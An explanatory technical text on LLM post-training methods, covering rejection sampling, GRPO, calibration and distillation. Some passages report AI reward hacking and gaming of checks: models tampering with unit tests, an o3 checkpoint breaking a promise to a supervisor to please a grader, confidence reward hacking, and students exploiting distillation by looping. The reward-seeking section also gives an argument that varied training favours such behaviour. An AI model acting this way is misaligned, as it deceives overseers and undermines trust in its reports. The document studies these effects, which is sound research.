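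How much this reduces accuracy varies widely. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used about 860,000 mathematics problems and took four new samples per prompt at every iteration. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6 on three tests before this training. Plain rejection sampling raised the average to 52.3, a version that limits how far each batch can move the model reached 56.1, and GRPO reached 56.3. Much of GRPO's advantage over a simpler policy gradient came from ignoring prompts with no correct response, which rejection sampling already does.

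Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap with Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems. On three sets of at most 100 prompts, GRPO led rejection fine-tuning by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points. Rejection fine-tuning barely changed the base model's accuracy of 67.3%, even though Chaudhry searched over its settings and not over GRPO's. But the model was trained for several passes on a single draw of samples. Repeating the sampling and training three times, each time with samples from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, although re-running a model on a different machine could shift its score by up to 2.3 points. Together with Xiong and colleagues' result, this suggests that fresh samples and a large supply of prompts matter a good deal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of negative examples, since GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times and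 used a different learning rate.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model could write "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 408." A checker that compares only the final answer accepts this response, and the model is then trained to reproduce every token of it, including the incorrect "58".

Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common enough to matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) labelled 237 reasoning traces. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a genuine error. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of solutions with correct answers failed at least one check on their reasoning. The two figures come from different tasks and different standards, both imperfect. The two review procedures behind the first figure agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79% of the time.

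The share of accepted responses that are lucky guesses should be higher on hard prompts. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the model works out the answer 2% of the time and guesses otherwise. The filter then accepts the 2% of responses that were worked out and the 24.5% that were guessed correctly, so 92% of accepted responses are lucky guesses. If the model works out the answer 90% of the time, lucky guesses make up less than 3% of accepted responses. Sampling a hard prompt until it yields a correct answer therefore adds prompts to the dataset but does not lower the share of lucky guesses.

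Passing a test suite does not guarantee a correct program either. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looked for software patches that passed the tests but were wrong, confirmed them with counterexamples, and turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. Two people independently judged 15 of the flagged patches. One found 10 incorrect and the other found 12, so some of the flags were doubtful. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers can also reject answers equivalent to the expected one, and that superficial cues can sway model judges. If a checker accepts "408" but not "408.0", the model is trained to prefer the accepted format.

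Checking the reasoning seems to help over repeated rounds of training. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training* trained a model on its own solutions to school mathematics problems and then tested it on MATH-500, a harder test.

| Filter | Start | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 46.0% | 41.4% |
| Correct final answer | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Correct answer and checked reasoning | 45.5% | 48.6% | 51.2% |

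*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Hou et al., 2025) suggests that a reasoning trace can be useful for training even when its final answer is wrong. It compares fine-tuning on two sets of 19,000 long traces for the same prompts, one with only correct answers and the other with only incorrect answers. A 14-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on the incorrect set scored about 32 points higher on the 2024 AIME than its instruction-tuned counterpart, though it scored 5 to 10% lower across benchmarks than the same base model fine-tuned on the correct set. Long traces often contain attempts at self-correction, which a filter on the final answer does not measure.

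### Easy prompts and narrow responses

The filter also changes which prompts the model trains on. With four samples, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time yields at least one correct response 34% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. A prompt that it solves 90% of the time almost always yields at least one. If developers keep every correct response, the easy prompt contributes 3.6 examples on average and the hard one 0.4, a ratio of 9 to 1. Keeping at most one correct response per prompt reduces this to about 3 to 1.

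In Chaudhry's mixed set, the base model solved 34 of the 100 prompts at most once in eight tries. After 192 attempts at each prompt, these 34 yielded only 595 of the 7,961 accepted responses, or 7%. GRPO's largest gains came on test problems of this difficulty, where it scored 41% to 58% and rejection fine-tuning scored 23% to 30%. Removing prompts that the base model always or never solved in eight tries did not help, perhaps because the number of examples for each prompt still rose with its pass rate.

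Lambert describes two ways to select responses with a reward model. The first keeps the best response to each prompt, and the second keeps the highest-scoring responses overall. In his example with five prompts, the second method keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. Preference data do not set a common zero point for scores across prompts, so the second method may favor some prompts for reasons unrelated to response quality.

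Repeated rounds can also narrow the range of responses. In the running example, a second round with unlimited samples would change nothing, because A and B always pass. But a batch of only four accepted responses would be all A or all B 13% of the time. A model that fitted such a batch exactly would lose the other response permanently, because no later round could sample it.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, isolated this effect by updating Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its correct or only its incorrect responses. Training on correct responses raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k below the base model's for k above 8. Training on incorrect responses improved pass@k for almost all k up to 256. The results differ because reinforcing a sampled token takes probability from every alternative, including other correct ones, while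 penalising a token shifts its probability to alternatives the model already favours. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that the variety of responses shrank faster under rejection sampling than under GRPO, and that progress slowed once variety was low. However, the standard reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO also ended below the base model at pass@256 in Zhu and colleagues' runs.

### Use in training pipelines

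STaR, an early version from 2022, generated one response per problem by choosing the most probable token at each step. According to Xiong and colleagues, each round restarted from the original pretrained model. For difficult problems, the developers put the answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. This brings hard problems back into the data, but it can also encourage reasoning that merely justifies a known answer.

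Meta used reward models to filter its language models' outputs. According to Lambert and Timbers, each round of Llama 2's later training in 2023 combined rejection sampling with PPO. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta dropped reinforcement learning and ran six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO, using the best models from each round in the next.

DeepSeek-R1's second round of SFT, between its two stages of reinforcement learning, used outputs filtered by rejection sampling. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which developers mix such outputs with other examples, often around 800,000 in total. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical tasks whose developers followed R1's approach, sampling four candidates per prompt. A second model rejected incoherent or shortcut reasoning, which left about a million traces. The developers then fine-tuned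 the earlier pretraining checkpoint on these traces.

When training restarts from an earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint learns from responses written by a later model. The target is the later model's filtered output, so the best-of-n bound applies to the target's distance from the later model, not from the checkpoint being trained.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the same method as a way to carry progress from one reinforcement learning run to another. If a run collapsed, or a better mid-trained checkpoint became available, the team fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on responses saved from the run and resumed reinforcement learning from there. About a million responses were enough to match the model that had produced them, and far larger sets risked leaving too little variety for further reinforcement learning. Including responses with wrong answers worked about as well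 as using correct ones alone, but the team had more than enough correct responses and used only those. For a fixed number of tokens, adding prompts helped more than adding responses per prompt. Responses from several strong checkpoints led to better results after reinforcement learning resumed than responses from the last checkpoint alone.

To build the final model, Microsoft AI combined filtered traces from three specialist models: one for science and competitive programming, one for software agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety examples made up 33% of the mixture but only 2% of its tokens, because the reasoning traces were much longer. The team found it important to balance the number of examples, and the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety. A short final stage of reinforcement learning then improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary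 refusals.

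## Reinforcement learning: rewards in place of answers

Reinforcement learning trains on grades directly, rather than converting them back into examples to copy as rejection sampling does. Its data consist of prompts and a grader, with no responses. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", an answer checker contains the number 408, but the data include no example of a response that ends in 408. When the grader is a program, such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When no program can check a response, developers usually grade it with a reward model.

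The plain objective, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes out, is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over the policy's own responses to a prompt x, r(x, y) is the grader's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which is a reverse KL divergence.

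### The best policy under a KL penalty

The derivation of DPO relied on a formula for the policy that maximises J:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To prove that no other policy does better, solve the formula for r and put the result into J. The terms then regroup as

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

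The table applies the formula to the mid-trained model from the running example. The answer checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The last row instead uses the scores fitted to raters' comparisons.

| Grader | β | A (worked 408) | B ("408") | C ("418") | D ("I'm not sure") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Answer checker | 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.035 |
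| Answer checker | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| Answer checker | Close to 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference scores | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.009 |

With β = 0.5, the best policy still answers "418" 7% of the time, because removing the last few errors would add more to the penalty than to the reward. On J, the reference model scores 0.58, a model that is always right scores at most 0.73, and the policy in the table scores 0.77. As β approaches 0, the target approaches the one that rejection sampling reaches by keeping every correct answer.

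Training on the preference scores produces a different policy, which mostly gives worked solutions. "418" has a probability of 13%, and "I'm not sure" nearly disappears, as it did under DPO. A learned reward model also makes errors, which a policy trained against it can exploit.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Since nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, training approaches the target through samples. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, repeats the following steps.

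1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy. Say there are eight.
2. Grade each one. If two are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.
3. Subtract the group's average reward (0.25) from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation (0.43). The correct responses get +1.73 and the others −0.58. This number is the response's advantage.
4. Raise or lower the probability of every token in a response in proportion to that response's advantage. A limit stops the push once a token's probability has moved too far, often by about 20%, from its value when the model sampled it.
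5. Apply the KL penalty, if there is one, update the parameters and draw new samples.

PPO, an older algorithm, normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so, like rejection sampling, it reinforces a wrong step in a solution that still ends in 408.

When all eight responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group affects training only through the penalty. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in about two groups in three (0.95⁸ = 0.66). Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the target slightly. For a right-or-wrong reward, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward difference between right and wrong responses, much as a smaller β would. GRPO's target is therefore closer to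 pure reward maximisation than the formula suggests for the same β.

### What the grader does not check

If two responses earn the same reward, the reward gives no reason to prefer either. The KL penalty keeps A and B at the ratio of 31 to 27 that they had in the reference model, however small β becomes. Some developers leave the penalty out. With β at 0, every mixture of A and B is equally good, so the result depends on the path that training takes. Under the simplified update rule used in earlier sections, a response's unnormalised log-probability rises in proportion to its current probability, so the more common correct response pulls ahead. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, A has a probability of 0.71 and B has 0.28, although the checker scores them equally. Random sampling adds further drift. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* notes that in practice this objective can produce policies that put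 much of their probability on a single output.

Training can also change traits that the grader never measures, if they correlate with reward. In the formula for π*, as 1/β grows, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward. In the example, the checker does not assess working, but every solution that shows working is correct, so the share of such solutions rises from 31% to 49% at β = 0.5.

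*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with reproductive success. One experiment used GRPO on a policy small enough to calculate exactly. The reward depended on the quality of each action, and the experimenters set how strongly quality correlated with a trait that was not itself rewarded. Traits with a positive correlation became more common, those with a negative correlation became rarer, and the equation closely matched the changes. Whether a trait becomes more common therefore depends on the responses the model already tends to write, as well as on the grader. If the model's worked solutions had been wrong more often than its bare guesses, the same checker would have made worked solutions rarer.

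### What right-or-wrong rewards do to calibration

Log loss pushes a base model towards giving each answer as often as it is right, but a right-or-wrong reward does not. For example, a model might be unsure which of three years a battle took place in. On questions like this, its most likely year is right 60% of the time, the next 30% and the last 10%. Log loss is lowest if the model gives the years probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the expected reward is highest if it always gives the most likely year. Doing so raises accuracy from 46% to 60%, but it also raises the probability on that year to 100%. A KL penalty with β = 0.5 reduces this overconfidence but doesn't remove it, since the target then puts 75% on an answer that is right 60% of the time. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong year, so any guess that might be right earns more on average.

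*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* makes the same distinction. Its theory predicts calibration only for models trained with cross-entropy. The theory does not rule out calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, but it gives no reason to expect it.

A model can also state its confidence as a number, which need not match the probabilities it samples from. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

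r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². An honest 60% earns 0.36 on average, whereas claiming certainty about the same answer earns 0.20. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

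Replacing the squared term with the logarithmic score, the one behind log loss, can give a deliberately wrong answer more reward than an honest attempt. The year with a 60% chance of being right then receives −0.07 on average, even with a perfectly calibrated q, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to suitably scaled scoring rules if they are bounded, but the logarithmic score is unbounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls the problem confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on practical datasets, and gives conditions on the rewards for right and wrong answers that prevent it.

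In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The team removed one, both or neither of these from the supplied text, so many questions could not be answered reliably. Each calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

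| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

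The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, so training with the right-or-wrong reward could do little further damage here. The calibration error fell on HotpotQA and rose on the other tests. After training, it almost exactly matched the share of wrong answers (0.37 with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, and 0.46 with 54% on the other tests), as one would expect from a model that claims near-certainty every time. The probabilities of its answer tokens were hardly better calibrated, with an error of 0.36 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, in which the model usually commits to an answer before writing it down.

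The new reward accounted for most of the improvement. When asked to analyse its uncertainty, the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. On mathematics problems, the confidence reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Adding a short SFT stage on 500 analyses of uncertainty lowered the error further, to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated tests dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

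Such rewards restore only part of what a right-or-wrong reward takes away. A model can still give the same year every time and attach "60%" to it. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is also large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence tends to collapse to a few values. The model samples the number as text, so the calibration loss can affect it only through a reward. The paper therefore proposes reading confidence from the model in a way that allows direct gradients.

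*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, and separates the two objectives. Its method matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics and programming and had the best calibration of the methods tested. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns the best possible policy, not how training reaches it.

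### Two readings of a reward

A checker that accepts only 408 as the answer to a multiplication problem can reinforce two different ways of answering. A model might work out the product, or it might work out what the checker will accept, which is nearly always the product. If the answer key is wrong, a model that tries to obtain reward would give the key's wrong answer, whereas the developer treats the reward as evidence about the task and would want the model to ignore the mistake.

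*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has only learned habits that score well does not count, even if it scores just as highly. The definition covers both models that pursue reward for its own sake and those that pursue it to protect some other goal.

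Rates of cheating do not distinguish between the two readings. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports a test by the security startup Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. These rates are low, but a reward-seeking model would also avoid cheating if it expected a grader to penalise it.

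To test whether models side with the grader or with users, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where an OpenAI grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences swapped, using ordinary next-token loss for both. If the code follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is siding with the grader. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model could not imitate that behaviour from them.

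The team included the opposing preference because an early version without it failed. When models were told only that the grader liked a style, they inferred that users or developers liked it too, so a change of style could be a sincere attempt to please the user. To check the method, the team built three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right one in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

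The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a test involving a promise, but mixed on two other tests that the team examined separately.

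They also tested a case where satisfying the grader conflicts with being honest. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then turns out to need it to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
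|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so nearly all of its change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. Honest behaviour in the late checkpoint therefore depended heavily on a belief about grading, much more than it had earlier in the run.

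Models that had learned to tamper with unit tests were also more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. Cheating does not necessarily spread to every setting, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which misbehaviour learned from flawed tasks appeared only where the model could see that a grader was present.

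The o3 evidence comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model would have. Fine-tuning on documents might also change more about a model than the intended belief. The team examined whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents and found that this did not account for the results.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a much less capable model, and Højmark and colleagues warn that poorly tuned documents can produce a null result. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run has this effect.

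### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A habit such as checking the units in a physics problem helps in a few environments (sets of tasks with their own graders). Working out what the grader rewards could help in nearly all of them. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more diverse. More broadly, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

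The hypothesis about diversity rests on a toy model, which a simplified numerical example can illustrate. Suppose 1% of a model's responses come from reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest come from habits specific to each environment and earn 0.4. The reasoning transfers fully between environments, and the habits do not transfer at all. With a single environment, the habits improve so quickly that they earn as much as the reasoning while it still produces only about 1% of responses. If the same amount of training covers 1,000 environments, each set of habits gets only a thousandth of the updates, but the reasoning benefits from all of them. By the time the reasoning produces half of all responses, the habits' average reward has risen only from 0.40 to about 0.43.

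In this version, reward-seeking that starts at 1% needs about 300 environments to reach half of the responses. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. *Physics of RL* found the same kind of relationship in its fuller model, where the boundary is nearly straight when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The result assumes that reasoning about the grader earns more reward than the alternatives at the start and transfers better than they do. These assumptions may not hold in real training. Arithmetic and careful reading also transfer across environments without involving any thought about reward, so varied environments could favour general competence just as much. The o3 results do not test the hypothesis either, because they compare earlier and later points in one run and do not vary the range of environments separately from the amount of training.

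## Distillation: another model as the target

In distillation, one model (the student) trains to match another (the teacher), which is usually larger or has had more training. Suppose the teacher is the target policy from the previous section's reinforcement learning example, which used an answer checker and β = 0.5. It gives probabilities of about 0.49 to A (408 with working shown), 0.42 to B ("408"), 0.07 to C ("418") and 0.02 to D ("I'm not sure"). A student with enough capacity and training learns the same four probabilities. This training doesn't use the checker, so the target includes the teacher's 7% probability of giving the wrong answer.

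### Three forms of distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, separate the methods by who writes the text and what the teacher supplies.

| Form | Writer of the text | What the teacher supplies | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | Teacher | Text | Cross-entropy |
| Matching probabilities on given text | Teacher, people or another model | A probability for every possible next token | Forward KL |
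| On-policy distillation | Student | A probability for some or all possible next tokens | Often reverse KL |

Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses is SFT with a model as the demonstrator. Each response is only one of the four possibilities, but over many samples the average loss has the same minimum as if the student were trained directly on the teacher's probabilities. If developers keep only the teacher's most probable response, the target is always A.

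When the teacher supplies probabilities on given text, the student sees the teacher's probability for every possible next token at each position. The loss is the cross-entropy of the student's predictions against those probabilities, so training lowers the forward KL divergence from the teacher to the student.

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger. If the student writes "17 × 4 = 58", it is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities for continuing from that mistake. Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as older methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

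### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

When a student can't match its teacher exactly, for instance because it is too small, the two directions of the KL divergence favour different students. Suppose the student can produce only two distributions, one concentrated on A and one uniform.

| | Concentrated student | Uniform student |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25 each |
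| Forward KL (teacher first) | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Reverse KL (student first) | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Forward KL is lower for the uniform student. The concentrated one gives B a probability of only 0.01 where the teacher gives it 0.42, and that term alone adds 1.57 to the sum. Reverse KL weights the terms by the student's own probabilities, so neglecting B adds almost nothing, while the uniform student's heavy use of C and D adds 0.95. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Here reverse KL favours a student that is right 98% of the time and forward KL favours one that is right 50% of the time, but the concentrated student almost never gives the teacher's second most likely response. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that responses became less varied as they moved from forward to reverse KL, and that the best choice depended on the task.

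### On-policy distillation as reinforcement learning

Let π be the student and q the teacher. Writing the reverse KL with its sign flipped, and splitting each response into tokens, gives

−D(π ‖ q) = E_π[ Σ_t ln ( q(y_t | x, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. This is an expected reward over the student's own responses. Each token earns the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability for it and the student's.

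If the mid-trained model is the student, its probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.31, 0.27, 0.35 and 0.07. Only B and C begin with the token "4", so the student gives that token a probability of 0.62. The teacher gives it 0.49, so the token's score is −0.24. The score for the next token is +0.68 if it is "08" and −1.37 if it is "18". An answer checker would give "418" a single score of zero, whereas the teacher's scores place most of the penalty on "18", the token that makes the answer wrong.

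Distilling from π\*, the best policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, has the same target as training against the checker, because that training already minimises the reverse KL to π\*. As in DPO, β times the log-ratio of teacher to reference model recovers differences in reward. Here it puts A ahead of C by 1.03, which matches the checker's one-point difference up to rounding.

On-policy distillation remains a form of imitation because the ratio includes the student's own probability. A checker gives "408" a reward of 1 however often the model outputs it, but the log-ratio shrinks as the student gives that answer more often and reaches zero when the two models agree. If the reward were ln q alone, the best student would always answer A. The method stops being pure imitation when the reward and the KL penalty are weighted differently. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) measures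 the teacher's reward relative to a reference model and multiplies it by a factor before subtracting the KL penalty. A factor of 1 gives ordinary distillation. With a factor of 2, the target in the example is right 99% of the time, compared with 91% for the teacher. In experiments on mathematics and code, factors above 1 produced a single student that outperformed all of its same-sized specialist teachers.

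Most implementations of on-policy distillation simplify the gradient. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact version, in which each token's update depends on its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. The common version keeps only the token's own log-ratio. This lowers the worst-case growth of the gradient's variance from the fourth power of the response length to the square, but each token's update no longer accounts for its effect on later tokens.

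### Does it help to train on the student's own text?

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* popularised the method in October 2025 with two arguments. The student trains on situations that its own outputs lead to, so errors compound less. The teacher also scores every token, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries a fixed amount of information however long the response is. The post cites results from Qwen3's developers, whose model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning on a teacher's responses. Starting from that model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

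In the lab's own replication, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps, using an estimated 9 to 30 times less computation than further SFT would have needed. The SFT figure is an extrapolation from 400,000 prompts to 2 million. The comparison with reinforcement learning leaves out the computation needed to make the teacher. In another of the lab's tests, distillation reproduced in under 10 steps what reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to find, but it needed the teacher that those 70 steps had produced.

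None of these comparisons isolates the effect of who writes the text, because the loss or the reward changes at the same time. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar varied the writer, the KL direction and the learning rate separately. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B teachers, each fine-tuned for one task, into Llama 3.2 1B students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with three random seeds per setting.

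The best average accuracy was 72% when training on the student's text and 73% when training on the teacher's. KL direction mattered more, with forward KL giving 71% to 73% in every setting and reverse KL giving 35% to 72%. The learning rate determined how much the model forgot and how sparse the updates were, meaning how many parameters stayed almost unchanged. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference to either, although earlier work had credited on-policy training with less forgetting and sparser updates. At the lower learning rate, scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points and 85% to 90% of parameters stayed almost unchanged. At the higher rate, the scores fell by 11 to 14 points and only 52% to 60% of parameters stayed almost unchanged.

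The gradients help explain why reverse KL is more fragile. For a possible next token v, the derivative of each loss with respect to the student's unnormalised log-probability is

forward: π(v) − q(v)

reverse: π(v) [ln (π(v)/q(v)) − D(π ‖ q)]

The forward derivative lies between −1 and 1, and it is large whenever the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it little. The reverse derivative is multiplied by π(v), the student's probability for the token. If the four responses are single tokens and a student gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.599 and 0.1, forward KL pushes A up with a strength of 0.489, and reverse KL with a strength of 0.008. Reverse KL can also produce very large updates when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none. It therefore depends much more on which texts the student trains on, and at the lower learning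 rate it did better on texts the student had generated.

On-policy text did help in some cases. Students trained on three-number arithmetic puzzles did 10% to 15% better on a harder four-number version when they had trained on their own text, under both KL directions. This advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning, where the strongest final results came from students trained on the teacher's text. On mathematics problems with longer solutions, averaging 622 tokens, on-policy reverse KL scored highest at the lower learning rate, but each setting was run only once. All the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote at most 2,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long agent tasks, where compounding errors should matter most. They do weaken explanations that attribute differences between SFT and reinforcement learning to on-policy data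 alone.

On-policy distillation may raise a student's accuracy without teaching it to solve new problems. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, used a teacher made by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting checkpoint. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%, but with 256 samples per problem it no longer outperformed the untrained student. After extra sampling and a manual review, the untrained student had solved 73 problems, and the trained student had solved 65 of those and no others. The teacher may have had few new solutions to offer because it was trained from the same checkpoint. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, found that after enough training on the teacher's text, adding on-policy distillation improved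 pass@k up to k = 32 over that training alone.

### How on-policy distillation fails

Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable" because its value is low only when the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. Several groups have since documented students that exploit it. In one of Cui and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-4B was the teacher for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and zero for the teacher. The loss fell smoothly throughout. Before training, the teacher already gave its highest scores to the student's long, repetitive responses, which were rare at that point.

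This can happen because the teacher scores text that it would never have written. Once a response has fallen into a loop, the next repetition is easy to predict. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) had a Qwen3-8B teacher finish looping student responses, and the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. Repeated tokens therefore get a log-ratio near zero, while most other tokens get a negative one. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that averaging over tokens makes this worse. A 100-token response that averages −0.2 per token improves to −0.02 if the student pads it with 900 tokens that score zero. Students can also exploit the average by stopping after a few safe tokens. The claim about reverse KL is true at its end point, since a student that matched the teacher everywhere would not loop, but it doesn't rule out looping during training.

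Researchers disagree about why the student's responses start getting longer. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, blame the interaction between the student's sampling and an objective that favours repetition. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces the growth to a mismatch in the markers that end a text. If the student uses one marker and the teacher uses another, training suppresses the student's marker, and the student's responses no longer end. According to *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), some growth remains after developers correct the mismatch, so the mismatch cannot be the whole cause.

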